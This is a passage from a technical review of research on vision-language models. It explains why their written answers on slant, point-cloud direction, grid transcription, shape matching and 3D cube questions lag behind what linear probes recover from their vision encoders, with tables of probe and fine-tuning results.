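With σ = 40° and F = 40°, the surfaces slant by 30° if they form a ridge and by 50° if they form a valley. The model must give a positive angle for a ridge and a negative one for a valley. There are 200 conditions, which combine ten values of σ between 25° and 60°, ten values of F between 5° and 60°, and two kinds of fold. The training set has 2,000 images and the test set has 400.

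People are not very accurate at this either. In earlier experiments, they judged such surfaces to be about 0.56 times as steep as they were, and told ridges from valleys 86% of the time. But their estimates did increase with the actual slant.

The VLMs' answers hardly varied with the image. Most were one of a few round numbers, usually 0°, 45° or −45°, which the study calls anchors. Changing the wording, describing the cue or including four solved examples did not help. One small model, Moondream, copied the "−23" from the prompt's format example. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 newer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of the 400 images, and Qwen3.6-35B answered 0° for 274. None of the 12, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, told ridges from valleys more than 58% of the time.

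### What the ridge probes recovered

To find out whether the encoder loses the slant, Zhang and colleagues trained ridge regressions on averaged features. (The name has nothing to do with the shape of the surface.) A ridge regression is a linear probe for continuous quantities. It chooses the weights **w** and constant b that minimise

Σ (y − **w**·**h** − b)² + α|**w**|²

where y is the true value. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps a probe with more features than examples from fitting noise. The score is

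R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ the average of the true values. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that always gives the average.

Probes on the connector output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an R² of 0.988 for optical slant, 0.884 for field of view and 0.828 for physical slant, and a classifier told ridges from valleys 96% of the time. The same probes at every encoder layer showed that optical slant became readable in the first transformer layer, where R² rose from 0.031 to 0.992. Physical slant became readable more slowly. Its R² rose from 0.329 after the first layer to 0.879 past the middle of the encoder, then fell to 0.769 in the last layer and recovered to 0.828 after the connector.

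Three other VLMs gave similar results at their best layers:

| Model | Optical slant (R²) | Field of view (R²) | Physical slant (R²) | Ridge or valley (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.879 | 0.995 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.997 | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Chameleon-7B | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

The values for physical slant are less impressive than they look, because the sign accounts for most of the variation. Over the 200 conditions, ridges average 34.4° and valleys −50.6°. A predictor that only distinguished ridges from valleys and gave the average for each would reach an R² of 0.926, which is higher than that of the probes on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Its average error would be about 10°, compared with 14.5° in Qwen2.5-VL, 10.2° in LLaVA-1.5 and 10.5° in PaliGemma for the probes on the vectors entering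 the language model.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that these probes gave between 333 and 354 different estimates for the 400 images, while the models' answers cluster. This difference doesn't show that the probes are accurate, because a linear regression almost never gives exactly the same number twice, even if its estimates are poor.

The better evidence is the R² of 0.988 for optical slant. This quantity has no sign, so the high score means that the probe recovers small differences in slant. A linear probe for physical slant can't make full use of it, because the signed answer is

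sρ = sσ − F/4

and the product sσ is not a weighted sum of s and σ. Even if the features held s, σ and F perfectly but separately, the probe's R² could not exceed 0.936, which is almost exactly what Chameleon reaches. So the encoder does seem to supply what the answer requires, but the language model would have to combine it.

### Three epochs of training, and a hundred

Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned to do this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on parts of its attention layers, apparently only in the language model. An epoch is one pass through the training images. Results on the 400 test images:

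| Epochs | Average error | Different answers given | Images with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 |
| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's average error was larger than the 42.5° it would have had by always answering 0°. After three epochs, its answers followed the slant, but its error was still larger than that of a baseline that uses only whether the surface is a ridge or a valley. After ten epochs, its error was far below both that baseline's and the linear probe's 14.5°. The fine-tuned model must therefore have extracted small differences in physical slant that the probe had missed.

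Little anchoring remains after 100 epochs, though Zhang and colleagues stress that some does. The test images have only 200 different true slants, so a perfect model would give 200 different answers, while this model gives 171.

The gap between probe and written answers also nearly closed for another continuous quantity, the angles of finger joints in photographs of hands. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) reports average errors of 6.1° for a linear probe and 20.0° for the most accurate written answers. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced the error in written answers to 6.5°.

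To find attention heads that cause the anchoring, Zhang and colleagues also disabled the heads of two Qwen models one at a time. None of the more than 1,000 tests produced answers that varied smoothly with the slant, which rules out a single head that overrides an otherwise correct estimate. Disabling heads could not have revealed an estimate if the untrained model never computes one.

### Which way the red points moved

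Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, trained the components of VLMs separately, which helps locate the fault. Their images show a cloud of 30 to 60 blue points and a shifted, rotated or resized copy in red. One question is which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones, for example "left" or "right". Other questions are whether the clouds are aligned and which of two images shows the better alignment.

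Four open-weight models, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, averaged between 47.7% and 54.7%, close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation direction. Untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question and 71% on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%, but these three were also at chance on rotation direction.

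Linear probes on five vision encoders identified the direction in 83% to 85% of cases overall. They scored between 97% and 100% on shifts and changes of size, but only 57% to 78% on rotations. A shift moves the whole red cloud relative to the blue one, so it shows in the clouds' average positions. In a rotation about the cloud's centre, points on opposite sides move in opposite directions, so the movements roughly cancel out on average.

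### The same task as a list of numbers

Gazak and colleagues replaced the image with the points' coordinates in text to test whether the language models can make the comparison. For points along a line, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on direction and from 47% to 89% on alignment. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved from 56% to 95.8% at judging whether a rotated cloud of points was aligned.

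The control shows that these models understand the question and can produce the right word. It is weaker evidence about spatial reasoning, because the text makes the task much easier. The program sorts each list by the first coordinate. On a line, a shift leaves the order unchanged, so the model can compare the first blue number with the first red one and ignore the rest. In the image, the model has to work out which points belong together.

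### Left and right at the answer position

Gazak and colleagues next trained probes to tell "left" from "right" at the position that produces the answer. These probes scored between 80% and 86% throughout the language models of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3, including the last layer. Hiding the answer words in the prompt changed the scores by less than 3 points. Yet the models themselves chose between the two words at random.

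The accuracy is nearly the same in every layer, which is surprising because the answer position starts without information about the image, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the words of the question attend to the image mostly in layers 7 to 18 of 28. A rough average of the image vectors, collected in the first few layers, might be enough to tell left from right.

The output layer gives each word n a score **u**ₙ·**h**, so its preference for "left" over "right" is

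(**u**_left − **u**_right)·**h**

where **h** is the vector at the answer position. Gazak and colleagues applied this formula at every layer, a method called the logit lens, and the right word won 48% to 51% of the time. They also compared the direction (**u**_left − **u**_right) with the probe's weights **w** and found them almost perpendicular, at angles of 81° to 88°.

The angle alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because it was about the same in fine-tuned models that chose the right word 94% to 98% of the time. A small overlap between the two directions, or a statistical link between different features, is evidently enough for a model to choose the right word, even when the angle suggests that the output layer doesn't use the direction in which the probe finds the answer.

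### Which layers have to change

Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the models with LoRA on 1,000 examples and left the output layer unchanged. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Trained part | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Connector | 49.1 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| Language model except its last five layers | 82.5 | 70.8 | 86.1 |

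Training the same part of LLaVA-NeXT's language model brought it to 84.2%. In all four models, training this part gave 96% to 102% of the improvement from training the whole language model. Training only the last five layers gave at most 17% of that improvement.

According to Gazak and colleagues, fine-tuning makes existing perception usable without improving it. They report that 1,000 training examples raised the models' own accuracy by 25 to 35 points but changed the accuracy of probes on the encoder by less than 1 point. The small change in probe accuracy is weak evidence that perception did not improve, because the probes were already near 100% on shifts and changes of size and could hardly improve.

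Two other results support the claim better. First, the models improved just as much when the encoder was frozen. Second, when the team trained the encoder and language model together and then undid the changes to the encoder, accuracy moved by at most 1.3 points. Undoing the changes to the earlier layers of the language model instead returned accuracy to between 52% and 55%.

As in the earlier experiments on matching points and comparing lengths, training with a frozen encoder shows that the encoder's features were sufficient for a language model, not just a probe. It doesn't show whether the original model already had a nearly correct computation for the task or none at all.

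The gains from fine-tuning are also narrow. After training on 1,000 examples of rotations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still identified the direction of rotation only at chance. Probes of the encoder are also weak on rotations, so the encoder could be part of the problem, though Gazak and colleagues attribute it to the language side. New colour schemes lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 11 to 30 points. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary x–y plots did not improve its reading of polar plots, which give an angle and a distance from the centre.

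### Where the studies place the fault

LLaVA-OneVision 7B appears in both the chart and the direction experiments, with apparently opposite results. Probes for coordinates do much worse in its language model than in its encoder, which Tartaglini and colleagues interpret as a failure to pass the information from the encoder to the language model. Probes for direction score above 80% through the language model's last layer, so Gazak and colleagues place the fault later, where the model turns that information into an answer.

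Both can be right because the two tasks require different precision. A probe has to choose among 64 positions for one particular combination of shape and colour to locate a point, but needs only one bit about the whole image to tell left from right. The language model could collect enough information to tell left from right but too little to locate a point. Accuracy of 80% to 86% on a two-way choice also doesn't show that the signal arrives intact, as Gazak and colleagues say it does, because probes on the encoder reach 97% or more for shifts.

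Their fine-tuning results suggest that the failure occurs at an earlier stage than their probes indicate. If the answer position already held the direction in a usable form, training the last five layers should have been enough to turn it into a word. But the earlier layers, which collect information from the image, had to change. The final step from vector to word seems to matter more in counting, where Alghisi and colleagues improved accuracy by training the output layer alone. In the direction task, training only the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered 10% to 19% of the gain.

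The slant experiments fit either account. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the step from representation to language, but in three of their four models they probed only up to the point where the image vectors enter the language model. In the fourth, Chameleon, which processes image and text in a single transformer, R² for physical slant falls from above 0.9 to 0.065 in the last layer. They take this as evidence that the final step discards the slant. But the probe uses the image positions, and the answer comes from a later position, which could have received the slant information several layers earlier.

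In the slant probes, the connector preserved at least 95% of the R² from the encoder's later layers. For slant, at least, any failure after the encoder must therefore come from how the language model uses the vectors it receives. The other two studies did not probe the connector separately.

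## Shapes with names and shapes without

When Gazak and colleagues replaced an image of points with a list of coordinates, language models compared the points much better. Several studies from 2026 suggest that, more generally, VLMs use visual information well only when they can turn it into words. If so, a model could match two stars by recognising both as "star", but it couldn't match two squiggles this way.

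### The same grid in symbols and in squares

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) compared two ways of drawing the same pattern. Each of the fifteen patterns is a 15-by-15 grid with 24 to 94 of its 225 cells filled. One image shows a "#" for every filled cell and a "." for every empty one. The other shows the filled cells as black squares on white without gridlines, so neighbouring filled cells merge. The model receives both the symbols and the squares as pixels in an image.

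Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to transcribe the grids by eye, without code or image-processing tools. Cell accuracy is the share of cells they got right. Most cells are empty and easy to get right, so Levental relies more on F1, which measures how well a model finds the filled ones. Precision P is the share of the cells the model marks that really are filled, recall R is the share of filled cells that it marks, and

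F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The results in per cent:

| Model | Image | Cell accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | symbols | 90.6 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| | squares | 66.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | symbols | 91.3 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| | squares | 65.9 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | symbols | 83.9 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| | squares | 73.3 | 50.8 | 20.0 | 28.7 |

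The accuracies on squares are worse than they look. On average, 60 of the 225 cells are filled, so an empty transcript would be right on about 73% of cells, which is equal to Gemini's score and higher than the other two models' scores. Marking cells at random would give a precision of about 27%, not far below Claude's 34.5%.

The models failed on squares in different ways. Claude marked too few cells, 45 on average, and often put them in the wrong place. ChatGPT marked too many in the dense grids, between 112 and 133 where 78 to 94 were filled, and some of its rows had 16 or 17 cells. Gemini did best on the five sparsest grids, with an average F1 of 68.0%, but on denser ones it drew the same L-shapes whatever the image showed. Even with text symbols, Gemini failed once more than about a third of the cells were filled, and wrote crosses or large letters instead.

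### Differences other than text

The black squares have a name, since any of these models can output "black square", but they aren't text. The two images also differ in other ways. In the symbol image, every empty cell contains a dot, so a model can count along the row. In the other image, an empty stretch is plain white, and the model has to estimate how many cells would fit. The answers also apparently use the same two symbols as the symbol images, so for those images the model only has to copy.

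Levental tried three other versions to find out what matters. Adding gridlines raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%, so invisible cell borders are not its main problem. The other two versions used only three of the grids. In one, each square contained a small "0" or "1". In the other, the cells were Unicode characters that look like black and white squares. F1 in per cent:

| Model | Symbols | Squares with 0 or 1 | Square characters | Plain squares |
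|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 84 | 79.6 | 68.8 | about 35 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | about 63 | 85.7 | 76.6 | about 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | about 84 | 51.1 | 73.7 | about 39 |

The first and last columns are approximate, and some of their values seem to come from all fifteen grids. Levental writes that ChatGPT did worse with the digits than with plain squares, but these figures show that it did better.

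The digits helped, much as words in the cells helped models count BlindTest's rows and columns. The digits turn the image into text, but they also put a separate object in every cell. The square characters may also help by acting as separate objects, since there are gaps between them. Gaps alone greatly improved some models' counting of circles.

The evidence is also limited. The study has one author, and each model transcribed each set of images once, through its public chat website, which may resize images. A second run with Gemini gave worse results, and Levental reports the better run. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) raises similar concerns about the single author and the chat websites. The gap of 34 to 54 points in F1 is too large to be due to chance alone, but its cause is still unclear.

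### A probe for both kinds of grid

Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had an internal text reader that keeps track of positions, and a less precise way of processing everything else. Both kinds of image go through the same encoder, but it may not represent them equally well. Encoders such as CLIP learn from captions, which may repeat the words in the image, so such an encoder could represent each "#" clearly but blur the positions of squares inside a large black region. The answers would show the same gap if the encoder represented both equally well and the language model was only better at using the features of text.

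Probes could separate these explanations, but only in an open-weight model with the same gap. Researchers would train one probe on the encoder for each kind of image to tell which cells are filled. If both probes were near perfect, the gap would have to arise after the encoder. If only the symbol probe were near perfect, the encoder would be a likely cause. Training a probe on symbols and testing it on squares would also show whether the encoder represents "filled" the same way for both.

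*Grid2Matrix* provides half of this experiment. Its images are grids of coloured squares, and the model has to write the number that stands for each colour. With three colours, guessing gets 33% of the cells right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 71.2% right on 4-by-4 grids and 35.0% on 12-by-12 grids. A probe on its encoder got 99.9% right on 20-by-20 grids and 100% on 32-by-32 grids.

The researchers also probed the version of this encoder from before it was trained as part of the VLM, and it scored 95.5% and 75.4% on the same two sizes. So an encoder trained on captioned images can lose detail in dense grids of squares, and later training largely fixed that here. Even the original encoder did well on grids with more cells than Levental's, which makes it less likely that a similar encoder would lose most of his squares. But the study has no grids of symbols, so we can't tell from it whether the encoder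 represents those even better than squares.

Its results for commercial models are also evidence against a general inability to locate squares without text. Gemini 3 Flash got 99.2% of the cells right on 12-by-12 grids and 87.8% on 20-by-20 grids.

### Matching things with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* argues that a model matches two things by naming both and comparing the names, and fails when it has no name to use. The "words" in the title are these names, not printed text. The researchers tested the claim with four-way matching questions like those Fu and colleagues used.

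The test on photographs of objects compared parts that have a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, with parts that don't, such as the joint between handlebars and stem. Sorting the marked points by hand gave 11,362 questions about named parts and 11,792 about unnamed ones. The test on drawings compared ten common shapes with random squiggles. The test on faces compared celebrities the model could identify with invented people, and the test on paintings compared works by artists the model could identify with works by artists it could not.

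The readout compares the vectors **r** in a small region around the marked item with the vectors **c** around each candidate:

score = Σᵣ max_c cos(**r**, **c**)

Each reference vector counts only its best match, so the regions need no averaging. The readout uses the layer of the language model where it works best. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent, with items that have a name before the slash and those without one after it:

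| Task | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts | 53.8 / 40.3 | 65.3 / 47.9 | 68.6 / 61.6 |
| Drawn shapes | 99.7 / 57.1 | 99.9 / 37.7 | 100 / 86.1 |
| Faces | 83.9 / 65.7 | 85.2 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 74.1 |
| Art style | 72.0 / 47.8 | 73.0 / 37.2 | 68.2 / 51.2 |

The model does better on every task when the shapes have names. Written reasoning helps it match named parts but lowers its accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. In one published example, a smaller Qwen model describes a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and picks a candidate to fit this description.

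But the readout also does worse on every unnamed set, so those items are probably harder to tell apart visually. A star and a circle differ more than two tangles of line do. For art style, the readout does hardly better than the immediate answers on unknown painters, so this task shows little sign of unused information.

The researchers also used the logit lens to look for the names inside the models. In Gemma 3 12B, a patch of a star first gave unrelated words, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star" as the layers progressed. A patch of a squiggle gave "legs". This shows that names become available in the late layers, but not that the model uses them to choose its answer.

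### Teaching names for squiggles

A more direct test is to give the squiggles names. The researchers trained two small models to name ten squiggles, using single images with at most two shapes, so the models never practised matching across images. They tried random strings such as "0QK2Z2", people's names and names of ordinary objects. Accuracy on the matching task, in per cent, where chance is 25:

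| Model | Before | Random strings | People's names | Object names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5 | 65.1 | 41.0 | 50.5 |

After this training, Qwen3-VL-2B matched shapes by name in its written reasoning. It labeled the marked squiggle a "stack of bricks", gave one of the candidates the same label, and chose that candidate.

But learning ten names also means learning to tell ten shapes apart. The readout's accuracy also rose after training, at every layer in Qwen3-VL-2B, so the training changed how the model represents the shapes as well as what it calls them. A useful control would be to teach a model to distinguish the same squiggles without naming them.

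A vision-language model can learn to match shapes without being taught names for them. After training on 1,000 matching questions about unnamed squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B matched new squiggles of the same complexity with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy on drawings of small mazes, which were not in the training set, rose from 34.2% to 99.4%.

To check whether the model had invented its own labels, the researchers collected the set of words that the logit lens gives for each shape. They measured how different two sets A and B are by

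D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no word in common. The model trained on matching had less distinct words for its shapes than the one trained on object names, although it was more accurate. The researchers conclude that it had learned to compare the shapes visually.

### Named shapes have the same gap

Zhang challenges the claim that names explain why decodable information goes unused. When the shapes are exact copies, a readout given the marked locations, as in *VLMs Need Words*, can be nearly perfect regardless of what the language model does. Any name that raises the model's accuracy will then shrink the gap between the readout's accuracy and the model's, even if the model leaves unused the same share of the information that reaches the answer position.

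Zhang therefore used the probe at the answer position, and drew nameable shapes with the same size and line thickness as the squiggles. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe beat the recalibrated answers by 21.3 points on squiggles and 19.0 points on nameable shapes. Names raised the accuracy of both the probe and the answers, so they seem to help the comparison but not the final step. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap was 6.0 points on squiggles and zero on nameable shapes, which fits the naming account better.

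Qwen3-VL-8B can also do both steps of matching by name separately. It can usually name the marked shape, and when given a shape's name, it always finds the letter next to that shape. By combining these steps, it should answer about 82% of the matching questions correctly, but it answered only 63%. In *VLMs Need Words*, the same model scored 99.7% on common shapes. The two studies used different drawings and answer formats, so how well a model matches by name may depend on such details.

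### Familiar letters and unfamiliar scripts

Letters make a natural test because some scripts are familiar to a model and others are not. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models pairs of characters and asked whether they were the same. In half the pairs, the second image was a rotated, smaller or identical copy of the first, and in the other half it showed a different character. The unfamiliar characters come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, though these include familiar ones such as Greek. Accuracies in per cent, where chance is 50:

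| Model | Rotated: printed English | Rotated: handwritten English | Rotated: Omniglot | Resized: printed English | Resized: handwritten English | Resized: Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 76.1 |

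When characters are resized, the models get nearly all English letters right but about a fifth to a quarter of the Omniglot pairs wrong, which supports the idea that familiarity helps. But the smallest copies are a tenth of the original size, and a familiar letter is easier to recognise when its details are blurred, so lost detail may explain some of the gap. On identical copies, where no detail is missing, five of the six models tested scored at least 96% on Omniglot.

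The rotation results fit the naming account poorly. All four models do slightly better on Omniglot than on handwritten English, even though English letters have names. Qwen3-VL-8B answers "No" to almost every question, even when the second image shows the same printed letter.

Names don't explain the results for pictures of objects either. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of rotated photographs as copies and 84.8% of rotated sketches. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85.3% of the photographs and 73.2% of the sketches. Both models named the object correctly in more than 94% of the sketches.

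Qiu and colleagues also compared encoder features before and after rotation. The similarity stayed relatively high in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, and they infer that the language model loses a signal the encoder retains. High similarity alone doesn't show this, because an encoder that gave every character the same vector would score 1. Features of different characters must also be less similar than features of the same character before and after rotation.

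Adding two solved examples to the prompt greatly improved GPT-5.2's performance, even though the characters still had no names. On Malayalam characters, the share of rotated copies it recognised rose from 34.0% to 85.1%, while its accuracy on pairs of different characters fell only from 93.6% to 91.5%. On Braille, the share of rotated copies recognised rose from 7.7% to 73.1%. The examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of GPT-5.2's failure came from how it interpreted the question or how readily it said "Yes", rather than from an inability to compare shapes without names.

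## Cases where the vision encoder is at fault

Most of the experiments so far place the fault after the vision encoder, but the first diagnosis was that the encoder itself was at fault. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for different pictures that an encoder represents with nearly the same features, and found that VLMs often failed on them.

### Pairs that CLIP hardly distinguishes

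The team used CLIP and DINOv2 to compute two vectors, one from each model, for every picture in a set drawn from the ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics collections. It kept pairs of pictures whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. DINOv2 captures more visual detail, so the team took a large difference between its vectors as a sign that the pictures look different. The team calls these "CLIP-blind pairs".

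From these, the team built a test called MMVP, with 150 pairs of pictures and 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which means they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, the best model in late 2023, got 38.7%. Every other model except Gemini scored below 25%.

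The original LLaVA got only 5.5% of the pairs right, much worse than guessing. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets the pair wrong whenever the right answers differ, so LLaVA probably did this for most pairs. We would expect this if the encoder couldn't distinguish the pictures, but also if the language model didn't use them.

Swapping the two answer options (40.3%) or relabelling them (37.3%) barely changed GPT-4V's score. Tong and colleagues infer that the fault is in the encoder, not the language model. These checks rule out a strong bias toward one option, but a language model without such a bias can still fail to use visual features.

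### Shared weaknesses

The team used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint. It then tested ten CLIP-type encoders without a language model by having them match pictures to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each kind of question. The original CLIP averaged about 20%, and the best encoder averaged 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data helped only with colour and with the state of things, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind. No encoder scored above 26.7% on orientation or on text in the picture.

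VLMs tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as CLIP. Across the nine kinds, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. It was 0.79 for Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V.

These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only nine data points. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The high values for Bard and Gemini may mean that their encoders share CLIP's weaknesses, as Tong and colleagues suggest, or that some kinds of question are harder for any model.

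The matching test also depends on CLIP's text encoder, which VLMs don't use. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP did much worse than LLaVA at naming parts of animals, such as an ear or a tail, although LLaVA uses the same type of image encoder. CLIP can therefore fail to match a picture to a description even when its image features contain the answer.

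### Adding a second encoder

A more direct test of the encoder is to change it. Tong and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA on a weighted sum of both encoders' features,

**h** = α **h**_CLIP + (1 − α) **h**_DINOv2

They also tried interleaving, in which each encoder has its own connector and the language model receives both sets of vectors, alternating by position. The last column is a score for following instructions:

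| Model | Features | Image width (pixels) | MMVP pairs right (%) | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 224 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| | CLIP | 336 | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| | 50% DINOv2 | 224 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| | 75% DINOv2 | 224 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| | DINOv2 only | 224 | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| | interleaved | 224 | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 336 | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| | interleaved | 336 | 31.3 | 81.8 |

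Changing LLaVA's visual features more than tripled its score, with the same language model and training recipe. This is the best evidence for the team's view. Adding the features weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, but interleaving them did not.

However, the table shows a larger gain without a new encoder. LLaVA-1.5 scores 24.7% with CLIP features, while the original LLaVA scores 6.0% with the same type of encoder and the same image size. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and a larger, more varied set of training examples. CLIP's features therefore supported many more right answers than the original LLaVA gave.

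The second encoder raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 6.6 points, or ten of 150 pairs, but lowered its accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 61.3% to 58.7%. Fu and colleagues claim that adding encoders will not help.

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports a similar improvement without a second encoder. Its method computes the probability of each next word with and without the image, then uses the difference to make the answer depend more on the image. With this method, LLaVA-1.5 performed about as well as the version with interleaved features. Takishita and colleagues also credit this study with showing that some of CLIP's apparent limitations come from its weak text encoder and from pooling.

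Pooling matters because the search for CLIP-blind pairs compared one vector per picture, while a VLM receives one for every patch. Even the pooled vectors are not identical. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so the vectors could still differ consistently between dogs facing left and dogs facing right. A trained readout may be able to use that difference even though it hardly affects the similarity.

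### Fourteen encoders and objects made of cubes

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tests such readouts on 14 frozen encoders: SigLIP-2, DINOv2, CLIP, a version of DINOv2 further trained on depth, and ten encoders from open-weight VLMs. Each object in the test consists of 10 to 15 connected cubes, and two pictures show it from opposite sides.

They averaged the patch features of each picture, joined the two averages, and trained linear probes on 100 objects, holding out each fifth of the objects in turn for testing. They repeated the training 1,000 times with shuffled labels. The last column below gives the 95th percentile of the shuffled runs' scores.

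For numbers, the score is the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values. For yes/no questions, it is the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" object a higher score than a random "no" object, so guessing gives 0.5. For the most common colours, it is the same kind of probability, averaged over colours.

| Question | SigLIP-2 | DINOv2 | CLIP | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | Shuffled |
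|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cubes | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Number of colours | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Number of visible floors | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Fits in a container? | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Column above a given height? | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Most common colours | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.53–0.54 |
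| Symmetrical silhouette? | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Cubes of a colour connected? | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58–0.59 |

The probes score well above the shuffled level on the numbers and the tall columns, and near it on symmetry and connected colours. A few of the symmetry and colour scores are slightly above that level, but one useless probe in twenty would exceed it by chance.

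The symmetry result is weak evidence about why VLMs fail, because people find the question hard too, with only 16 of 30 volunteers answering correctly. Connected colours are a better candidate for an encoder failure, since 26 of 30 people were right. The best VLM got 67% on this task, where always giving the more common answer would get 51%. Both the probes and the VLMs do poorly, as we would expect if the encoders lose the information.

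### A failed probe that later succeeded

Counting the cubes of each colour at first looked like another encoder failure, because probes on averaged features got all the counts right for at most 3.5% of the objects. The best VLM got them all right for 7.2%, while 28 of 30 people were right.

The researchers then generated more training objects and tried two readouts that keep the patches separate. One uses attention to learn which patches matter. The other applies a small network to every patch and adds up the results. The percentages of objects with every count right were:

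| Readout | Training objects | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | about 80 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Averaged features | 900 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Attention over patches | 800 | 61.7 | 44.7 |
| Sum over patches | 800 | 77.0 | 37.3 |
| The VLM's own answer | – | 3.0 | 4.0 |

More training objects helped even with averaged features, and the patch-level readouts improved the scores much further. They are also nonlinear, so the improvement doesn't come only from keeping the patches separate. The attention readout's accuracy on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14.7% with 200 objects to 42.0% with 400 and 61.7% with 800, and might rise further with more data.

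The information was therefore already in the encoder, and Qwen3.5-27B's language model could learn to use it. After the researchers trained only the language model on the same 800 objects, the VLM got 68.6% right. They did not repeat the larger test for symmetry or connected colours, so the weak results there could have the same cause.

A direct readout can also fail because it uses the wrong rule. In another task, the model must find which of three flat projections doesn't belong to an object shown in two pictures. A natural rule is to pick the candidate whose features are least similar to those of the pictures. This rule beats the opposite one, picking the most similar candidate, by 39 points with the Gemma4 encoders, but loses to it by 40 to 60 points with the Qwen3.5 encoders. A researcher who tried only the natural rule on Qwen3.5 might conclude that its encoder lacks the information,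 although the features clearly separate the candidates.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

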